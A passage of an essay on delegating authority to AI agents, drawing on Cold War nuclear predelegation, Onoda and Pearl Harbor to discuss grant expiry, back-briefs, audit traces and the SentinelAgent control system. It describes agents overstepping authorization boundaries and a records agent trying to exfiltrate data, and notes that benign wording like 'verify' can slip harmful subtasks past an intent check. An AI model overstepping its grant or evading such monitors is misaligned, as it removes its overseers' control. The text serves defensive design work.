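Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would hit only military forces. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to strike such targets was much less serious than one that would devastate cities.

The instructions also went out of date. By 1964 the main nuclear war plan let a president attack the Soviet Union while sparing China, which had fallen out with Moscow. The emergency instructions, codenamed Furtherance, did not give that option to a commander acting because the president was dead. They referred to the "Sino-Soviet" bloc, and Goodpaster confirmed in March 1964 that this meant all of its members (National Security Archive, 2018).

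Johnson's advisers proposed a correction in October 1968. In the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford says the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both countries. The new orders would direct the response at one country, allow a limited reply to a small or accidental attack, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day, but they took effect only after the Pentagon briefed the commanders.

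The documents differ on how bad the old orders were. The 1959 instructions to Strategic Air Command authorised retaliation against the enemy "identified as responsible", while Bundy's summary mentions only the Soviet Union. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, can't explain why the correction took until 1968. Secrecy may have contributed, since according to Burr even people writing top secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not freely discuss predelegation. An emergency grant of authority is also easy to forget because nobody uses it day to day. A company that changes an agent's ordinary permissions should check its fallback permissions at the same time.

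### An unsigned order in Cuba

The Soviet Union faced the same choice in Cuba in October 1962. Its forces there had short-range Luna rockets and cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, and nuclear bombs for aircraft. Commanders were able to use these tactical weapons, but historians still dispute whether they had the authority to do so.

At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, said that Moscow had authorised the use of tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had not signed the draft order Gribkov produced. The National Security Archive reports that Gribkov and other Soviet participants said Malinovsky had given permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba. The article *Warsaw Pact* states that General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island,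 never had this authority during the crisis. Both accounts could be true if Malinovsky gave permission in the summer and withdrew it by the time the crisis began.

The written record from the crisis is much clearer. On 22 October Moscow told Pliev to resist an invasion with all his forces except the nuclear ones. Five days later Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, prohibited the use of nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft "without orders from Moscow", and told Pliev to confirm receipt. If Pliev had lost contact before the first of these telegrams, he would have had to decide whether a remembered conversation carried more authority than an unsigned draft.

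Malinovsky's telegram gave Pliev no new authority if he lost contact with Moscow, whereas the American instructions could allow a commander to act in that situation. The Soviet rule made an unauthorised nuclear war less likely, but it risked an invasion destroying the weapons before Moscow could order their use. It also depended on obedience, because the warheads were still on the island and could be used without permission. On 20 November Malinovsky ordered 6 nuclear bombs, 12 Luna warheads and 80 cruise-missile warheads back to the Soviet Union, which removed the ability to use them in Cuba.

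### Hiroo Onoda's thirty years

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to Lubang, a small island in the Philippines, to wage guerrilla war. His orders were not to surrender or take his own life, and they had no end date. American troops soon captured the island, and Onoda withdrew into the hills with three other soldiers.

In late 1945, aircraft dropped leaflets with a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. Search parties later left newspapers and letters from the men's families. Onoda took them for enemy tricks. One of his companions surrendered in 1950, and the other two died in gunfights, the second in 1972. The group killed about 30 islanders, by common estimates.

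A Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda in February 1974. Onoda told him he would stop only on orders from a superior. The Japanese government located Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given Onoda his instructions and now sold books. On 9 March Taniguchi read out an order ending the mission, and Onoda obeyed.

Yamashita was far senior to Taniguchi and entitled to cancel the mission, which he did within about a year, but Onoda could not confirm that the order was genuine. HMS Conqueror, by contrast, received a genuine message from an admiral who had no authority to send it. Onoda's suspicion was reasonable at first, since an enemy might forge a surrender leaflet. But because he insisted on an order in person, he might never have stopped if Taniguchi had died.

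A grant can avoid this by letting an office and its successors cancel it, rather than one named person. It can also require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to start. In the supplier example, the company would lose an afternoon's work to a forged stop order, but a forged permission could cost it 50,000 euros. A distant expiry date would also have helped Onoda. Because his job was to operate behind enemy lines without contact, authority that needed renewing every month would have ended it almost at once.

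### A minimum that nobody can withdraw

*Rules of Engagement* explains that, under American rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever limits apply to the mission. But they may restrict an individual soldier's right to self-defense when the soldier is acting as part of the unit.

Under a rule in the same chapter, if a coalition's rules seem to conflict with the American right of self-defence, troops refer the question up the American chain of command and keep following American rules until they get an answer. The chapter also concedes that the line between self-defence and carrying out a mission is not always clear. General Lavelle's argument about North Vietnam's linked radars shows how far a commander can stretch a permission to defend.

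The principal has to define an agent's minimum. For the payment agent, this might be permission to save its work, label unfinished drafts, answer questions about what it has done and alert the user. If *G* is the set of permissions in its confirmed grant and *M* is the minimum, then

*M* ⊆ *G*

and the agent drops from *G* to *M* when it has gone too long without confirmation. Because nobody can withdraw *M*, it should contain only actions that would do little harm even if the user wanted the agent to stop completely.

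Eisenhower's arrangement worked the other way: losing contact could give a commander authority he didn't have while he could reach the president. His planners had a reason to accept this, because the attack they feared might itself cut the lines. In ordinary software it would be a serious flaw, because a broken cable could give an agent extra authority by accident, and an attacker could cut the cable on purpose to get the same result. If losing contact can only reduce what an agent may do, cutting the cable can delay work but can't give the agent more authority.

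### Tokens that work offline

The bank can check a signed token offline, but it can't tell whether the user has withdrawn the grant since the bank last downloaded a list of revoked tokens. Short leases limit how long a withdrawn grant remains usable, but if the issuing service fails, every agent whose lease expires before the service is repaired must stop.

Sharma and Shah propose that a grant record the maximum revocation delay that its issuer will tolerate. One way to use this figure, *R*, is to let the bank accept a request at time *t* only if

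*t* − *t*₀ ≤ *R*

where *t*₀ is the time of the last confirmation. The user can choose a different *R* for each permission, such as a day for reading invoices, an hour for drafting payments and zero for sending them. After the failure at 15:20, the payment agent could then keep drafting until 16:00 and keep reading invoices until 15:00 the next day. It could send nothing until the connection returned, because an *R* of zero requires a live check every time.

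### How long should a lease be?

A longer lease gives an agent more time to do damage after its grant is withdrawn, but a shorter lease has to be renewed more often, and a failed connection at any renewal can stop the work. With some invented figures, the company can estimate the lease length that balances these two risks.

Suppose that the user withdraws authority *w* = 0.01 times per working hour, or once in 100 hours. The agent handles *v* = 20 payments an hour, and each one it handles after a withdrawal costs the company *h* euros. A renewal fails with probability *q* = 0.001, and each failure causes a stoppage costing *s* = 50 euros. On average a withdrawal falls halfway through a lease of *L* hours, so the agent works for another *L*/2 hours without authority. The expected cost per hour is

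*w* × *v* × *h* × *L*/2 + *q* × *s*/*L* = 0.1*hL* + 0.05/*L*

The first term is the harm from stale actions and the second is the cost of stoppages. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

best *L* = √(2*qs* / *wvh*)

A payment drafted without authority is easy to reverse, so let *h* be 2 euros, the cost of the time it takes to find and delete the draft. For a transfer that has left the account, let *h* be 200 euros, the average loss after the bank has recovered what it can.

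| Lease | Hourly cost, drafting | Hourly cost, sending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | €1.01 | €2.00 |
| 30 minutes | €0.20 | €10.10 |
| 5 hours | €1.01 | €100.01 |

The best lease is 30 minutes for drafting and 3 minutes for sending. Making a mistake 100 times as costly shortens the best lease only tenfold, because the best length is inversely proportional to the square root of that cost. At 20 payments an hour, a 3-minute lease covers a single transfer, so the company might as well check before each one.

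Costly stoppages favor longer leases. If missing the deadline would cost 5,000 euros instead of 50, the best lease for drafting grows to five hours. If stale actions also became 100 times as costly, the best length would return to 30 minutes, but the company would pay 100 times as much per hour even with that lease. Eisenhower was in roughly this position. Either a stale action or a stoppage could have been disastrous, so no expiry time could have made the arrangement safe.

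The formula is least reliable for very short leases. It counts every failed renewal as a separate stoppage, but a two-hour outage that blocks 40 renewals of a three-minute lease stops the work only once. It also assumes that withdrawals come at random, though users may be more likely to change their minds just after seeing the first drafts. Errors in the guesses cause smaller errors in the lease length, since an estimate of *h* that is four times too high only halves the lease.

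### Stopping or continuing

Whether an agent should keep working through an outage depends partly on what the silence means. If outages have nothing to do with the user's decisions, then after five hours there is about a 5 percent chance that the user has withdrawn the grant, at the rate assumed above. Call this chance *p*, and let *b* be the value of handling a payment on time. Continuing is worthwhile if

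*p* × *h* < (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *b* is 5 euros, the right-hand side is 4.75 euros. The expected harm is 0.10 euros for a draft and 10 euros for a transfer, so the agent should keep drafting but stop making transfers. But a user who sees something going wrong might shut down the issuing service to stop every agent at once. In that case, the lack of a response probably means the user has withdrawn authority, and the agent should stop drafting too.

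The user needs to make this calculation when writing the grant. An agent that made it during an outage would be deciding how much authority it has, and it could put a high value on finishing the task because that is what it was assigned to do.

The case for stopping is strongest for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or publishing software, especially when many copies of an agent are running, because they may all go on making the same mistake with nobody able to reach them. Continuing makes more sense for reading, calculating and drafting, where a person will see the result before it has any outside effect. If agents stopped this work by default, anyone who could disrupt the network could also halt the work.

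Some operations are dangerous to leave half done. An agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database could do more damage by stopping there than by finishing. Its grant should specify safe stopping points and whether the agent should continue or undo its work to reach one.

Sometimes waiting causes irreversible harm, as when an agent is blocking an intruder who is trying to copy customer files. The argument for continuing is then strong, but it covers only the defensive action. The agent might be allowed to keep the intruder's connection closed but not to delete the accounts the intruder used. Eisenhower drew a similar line when he let commanders shoot down incoming bombers without calling him first but required them to make every effort to reach him before attacking the Soviet Union.

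An agent that keeps working during an outage should also report to the user what it did. A February 1957 draft of Eisenhower's authorisation required commanders to report any use of nuclear weapons to the president immediately, according to the summary in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*. If the payment agent reconnects at 17:40, it should send the user a list of the drafts it made after 15:20 and have its grant confirmed before it makes another.

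## Confirming what was understood and tracing who authorised what

The payment agent's list of drafts at 17:40 lets the user find mistakes the agent has already made. Armies try to find mistakes earlier by having subordinates reply to an order before acting on it. On US military radio, "roger" means only that the message arrived, while "wilco" means that the recipient understands it and will comply. When the exact words matter, the sender can ask for a *read-back*, in which the recipient repeats the message.

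US Army doctrine adds two checks that subordinates have understood an order. In a *confirmation brief*, immediately after the order, subordinate leaders explain the commander's intent, their own tasks and how their mission relates to those of other units. In a *back-brief*, after they have done some planning, they explain how they intend to carry out the mission. *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*, a management article in Chief Executive, recommends both checks to companies, along with commander's intent.

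In the supplier payments example, the payment agent could answer the 14:00 change in any of these ways.

| Reply | What the agent reports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | It has version 2 | It may have misread version 2 |
| Read-back | Brandt is off the list; the cap is 50,000 euros; nothing goes out before approval | It may think the change covers only new drafts |
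| Confirmation brief | The user wants Brandt to receive nothing this week, so the invoice agent's total is out of date | It may choose a bad way to correct the drafts |
| Back-brief | It will delete the 13:50 draft to Brandt, recalculate the total and then continue | It may do something else when the plan fails |

The last weakness is serious. In Shattuck's experiment, the company commanders briefed their orders back to the battalion commander, but nearly half of their later decisions didn't match what he wanted.

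### Short's reply in 1941

On 27 November 1941, as talks between the United States and Japan collapsed, the War Department sent message 472 to General Walter Short, who commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii, warning him that hostile action was possible at any moment. The Department directed him to undertake "such reconnaissance and other measures as you deem necessary" without alarming civilians, and to report the measures he took. In 1944, the Army Pearl Harbor Board investigated what followed, and ibiblio's *Critical Period* reproduces that part of its report.

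Short had three levels of alert. Within an hour he ordered the lowest, which guarded only against sabotage, and replied, citing the number of the message he was answering: "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." The reply was complete as an acknowledgement, but it didn't mention reconnaissance.

Three offices in Washington marked Short's reply "Noted". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote the word and his initials by hand, and General Leonard Gerow, the head of war plans, initialled a stamp. The stamp of General George Marshall, the chief of staff, had no initials beside it. Marshall had initialled General Douglas MacArthur's reply from the Philippines, which was filed on top of Short's. He told the Board that he didn't remember Short's reply but presumed he had seen it. The Board found no record that anyone had questioned Short's measures, although the commanders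 in the Philippines, Panama and the western United States had reported stronger measures in response to similar warnings.

Each side made assumptions about what it hadn't been told. Short thought Washington had forgotten that the Navy was responsible for long-range patrols, but he didn't say so in his reply. He assumed the Navy was flying them. According to *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, a later Pentagon review by Dorn (1995), he apparently never asked. The War Department assumed Short was taking precautions beyond those he had listed.

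Short also treated the silence that followed as approval. He testified that because there was "no comment that my action was too little or too much", he was completely convinced that Washington agreed. He had a strong motive to spread the blame when he testified, but the silence is well documented. It lasted until the Japanese attack on 7 December, which killed 2,403 Americans. Only four Army fighters got into the air, and the Army's anti-aircraft batteries played no part against the first wave. Dorn concluded that different choices by the commanders in Hawaii might not have prevented the attack but could have made the disaster smaller.

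The Board held that the War Department came to share responsibility for Short's actions because it asked for a report and then did not correct him. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, the Board faulted Marshall and Gerow for not telling Short that his alert was inadequate. The NSA's summary of the 1946 report by a joint committee of Congress says that the committee blamed the commanders in Hawaii and both departments in Washington. A newspaper account from that July, preserved by Papers Past, quotes the committee as saying that perhaps the administration's most notable shortcoming was "a failure to follow up orders and instructions".

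Comparing the order with the reply would have shown that reconnaissance was missing. Judging the rest would have been harder, because the order left the choice of other measures to Short. Asking for a report and then ignoring it may have been worse than not asking. Short told the Board that the situation would have been quite different if Washington hadn't asked for a report. A company that asks its agents to report back should therefore have a person or program answer each report with "accepted" or "not enough", and agents shouldn't treat silence as either.

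### The directed telescope

A commander can also check on subordinates without relying on their replies. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld popularised the term *directed telescope* for an observer whom a commander sends to look at a particular unit or problem and report back directly. Napoleon used trusted officers this way. In the Second World War, the British general Bernard Montgomery sent a group of young liaison officers to the front by day, and they described it to him in the evening. The Board noted that a courier could have reached Honolulu from Washington in 36 hours. An officer sent to look would have found the fighters on four hours' notice and the anti-aircraft ammunition stored some distance from the guns.

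The method brings the commander news that no intermediate headquarters has summarised, delayed or made to look better. But subordinates may regard the observer as a spy, and the US Marine Corps's manual *Command and Control* (1996) warns that using the method improperly can damage the trust a commander is trying to build. An observer who spends only an hour with a unit may also misunderstand it, and a commander who hears about one company's problems in detail may start giving that company orders directly, bypassing its own commander.

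In the supplier payments example, the equivalent would be a monitor that reads the bank's list of drafts and ignores the payment agent's account of them. Such a monitor could have detected false reports like those of General Lavelle's crews, because it wouldn't have relied on the people who acted. Employees whose work also appears in the records might resent the monitor, though the payment agent won't. The monitor needs access to sensitive data, so it needs protection too. It should report to the user and have no permission to change drafts, because otherwise the payment agent could have two supervisors giving it different instructions.

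### Back-briefs from agents

A language model can repeat its limits from its context without applying them later. In the MasDrift tests, supervisors had to state the user's authorization boundary in every handoff, and teams still overstepped it. Asking an agent to repeat its limits is useful mainly for finding any that have gone missing or changed, and ordinary software can do this more reliably by comparing version numbers and lists.

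A back-brief gives software more to check. Before its first call to the bank, the payment agent could submit a plan of the drafts it intends to make, with suppliers and amounts. A program could then compare each planned draft with the current list and add up the total. If Brandt appeared in the plan, the user would learn, before the agent had drafted anything, that it was working from the morning's list. The bank would still have to check the agent's actual calls, because the comparison covers only the plan.

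The agent must also be willing to point out a problem. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where a large difference in rank can stop a junior crew member from questioning a captain. They expect that training in following instructions can make a sub-agent similarly reluctant to challenge an orchestrator. A back-brief with a required field for conflicts and missing permissions would at least give the sub-agent an occasion to report them.

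### What a trace has to hold

Suppose that on Friday the user finds a draft for 4,200 euros to Brandt, made at 14:10 on the day of the change. To work out how it came about, the user needs a record of five things.

| Part of the trace | What it contains here | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user's instructions, in the user's own words | Whose authority was this? |
| Handoffs | The orchestrator's message to the payment agent and the grant that went with it | Did a limit change on the way? |
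| Version in force | Version 2 existed from 14:00; the payment agent still held version 1 | Was the authority stale? |
| Check | The bank compared the draft with version 1 and allowed it | Could anything have stopped it? |
| Effect | A draft exists, and no money has moved | What needs undoing? |

This trace suggests that version 2 hadn't reached the payment agent and that the bank was checking against the old list. If the agent had acknowledged version 2 at 14:05, the same draft would suggest that the agent was at fault instead. A log that recorded only "payment agent created draft, 14:10, permitted" would be consistent with either explanation.

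Surapani and colleagues call the underlying problem the *attribution gap*. Even when every agent in a chain presents valid credentials, nobody may be able to connect the final action to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 28 percent of organisations in the survey could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. This figure is best treated as rough because Strata sells identity management products.

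Their review describes three reasons why tracing is harder with many agents: somebody has to match events from systems with different clocks and formats, agents in the middle may summarise or discard the original task, and every log has to survive until the investigation. They also suggest recording what each tool returned, since that may explain the next decision, and storing the log where the agents cannot alter it. A log this complete holds personal data and details of people's permissions, which makes it attractive to thieves. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically so that others can trace them, but it doesn't prescribe a design.

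Signed token chains can prove that whoever held a certain key passed on a certain permission, but not that the user understood the permission would lead to this particular draft, because a language model worked out the steps in between. Surapani and colleagues think more cryptography can't close this gap. Either a person has to approve each consequential action, or someone has to prove formally that it falls within the original instruction.

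### SentinelAgent

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, April 2026) describes a system designed to check an instruction's meaning as well as the permissions in chains of agents that cross US government agencies and contractors. Before delegating, an agent must ask a central service, which is ordinary software with no language model taking instructions. The service issues a token only if the request passes its checks, and it enforces six properties by fixed rules.

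| Property | What the service enforces |
|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | Attenuation, checked before the service issues each token |
| Policy preservation | Security rules attached to the original request stay attached; other organisations may add rules |
| Forensic reconstruction | Each token contains a hash of the one before, so an auditor can follow the chain back to a person |
| Cascade containment | After a violation, high-risk tools stop at once and medium-risk tools at their next check |
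| Scope-action conformance | An agent can make only the software calls on its list |
| Output conformance | An agent can return only the types of result on its list |

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits, and an intake agent lets a records agent read the citizen's file. The records agent tries to send the data outside the agency, but the service blocks the call because it isn't on the permitted list. The agent then makes a permitted query but tries to return a demographic profile, which the service also blocks because only records, summaries and counts are allowed.

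The check for the seventh property, *intent preservation*, is probabilistic. A filter first looks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the subtask contradicts the user's original goal. If it finds a contradiction but the subtask contains ordinary working words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones, the service still approves the subtask. This override prevents many false alarms, but it can also let through a harmful subtask that is worded this way.

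Patil tested the system on 516 invented scenarios, 150 of them attacks. The list of permitted calls caught 86.7 percent of the attacks on its own, and the output list caught the rest. Adding the intent check left the total unchanged but stopped 20 attacks earlier, before the agent received a token. With the intent check added, the system blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios.

The intent check was weak on its own, missing 20 of 23 harmful subtasks that Patil had disguised with careful paraphrasing. Training the small model on 190 examples of government delegation raised its detection of malicious subtasks from 1.7 to 88.3 percent in cross-validation, where each example is tested on a version of the model that didn't train on it. Patil also gives 88.3 percent as the trained model's score on the 150 attacks, but no whole number out of 150 produces that percentage, so the figure was probably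 carried over from the cross-validation.

The perfect overall score needs similar caution because Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges building each category of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. Further attacks in the same paper, including ten from a live agent, also failed. A program that explored 2.7 million states of the design found no violation of the six fixed properties. This is good evidence for the design but doesn't test whether the code follows it. For low-risk tools, "containment" means a later audit, and nothing limits what happens before it.

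Some harmful instructions are innocently worded. Patil lists eight, among them "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean supporting the community or selling data to insurers. The untrained model found no contradiction in any of them. A permitted query made for a forbidden purpose also passes the check against the list of allowed calls, and a biased decision passes the output check if its type is "eligibility result". The system can therefore show an auditor who allowed the query, but not whether anyone wanted it.

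Patil's token records the parties, permissions, intent and expiry time, but as defined, it has no field for the version of the user's instructions. An auditor could therefore reconstruct the whole chain behind the draft to Brandt without learning that the user had removed Brandt ten minutes earlier. Anyone who took over the central service, which holds the signing key, could also forge a chain. Patil suggests requiring signatures from two of three copies of the service. In a simulation, this setup survived the failure or corruption of one copy.

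### Who answers for the result

Even a perfect trace can show a series of reasonable steps that led to a bad outcome. Suppose the orchestrator has changed the user's "regular suppliers" to "approved vendors", as in the earlier example. The invoice agent finds an old, disputed invoice from a company that is still on the approved list. The payment agent drafts the transfer, and the user approves it in a batch of sixty. The trace shows where the meaning shifted, but no one in the chain did anything obviously wrong.

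Tomašev and colleagues use the *zone of indifference* to explain how small misunderstandings travel down a chain of agents. The term comes from the study of organisations and means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If each agent accepts any instruction that breaks no firm rule, it merely passes instructions on, along with any misunderstandings in them. The researchers want agents to stop and question a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous in context.

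Under military law, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. Under the rule for US Navy captains, quoted in Station HYPO's *U.S. Navy Regulations, 1990* (2021), a captain's responsibility for the command is absolute, with narrow exceptions, and delegating authority "shall in no way relieve" the captain of it. Dorn applied the same principle to Pearl Harbor, finding that many people shared responsibility for the disaster but that the commanders in Hawaii remained accountable for everything their units did or failed to do.

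A commander who hands over a task is therefore as responsible for it as before. This rule stops commanders from escaping blame by adding a layer of subordinates, and gives them a reason to read their subordinates' reports. Responsibility differs in this way from an orchestrator's budget, which shrinks as the orchestrator hands out parts of it.

Tomašev and colleagues would likewise hold each agent liable for those it delegates to. For irreversible tasks, they also propose *liability firebreaks*, points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for whatever follows or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. But an orchestrator's liability must ultimately fall on a person or company. Surapani and colleagues place an *operator* between the user and the orchestrator, the organisation that chooses the model, sets its policies and takes on operational responsibility.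 If the payment goes to the wrong company, the operator is the natural party to answer for how the orchestrator reworded the instruction, and the user for approving the batch.

How much blame the user deserves depends on what the user could see. Under the Navy's rule, a captain's authority is also "commensurate with his responsibility", and a captain can inspect the ship, train the crew and relieve an officer. A user who gets sixty drafts at 16:55 and one button marked "Approve" has nothing like that control. An operator could use such a button mainly to shift blame onto the user. If the screen showed that "regular suppliers" had become "approved vendors", and listed the three companies that qualified only under the second phrase, the user could make an informed decision about those three payments.
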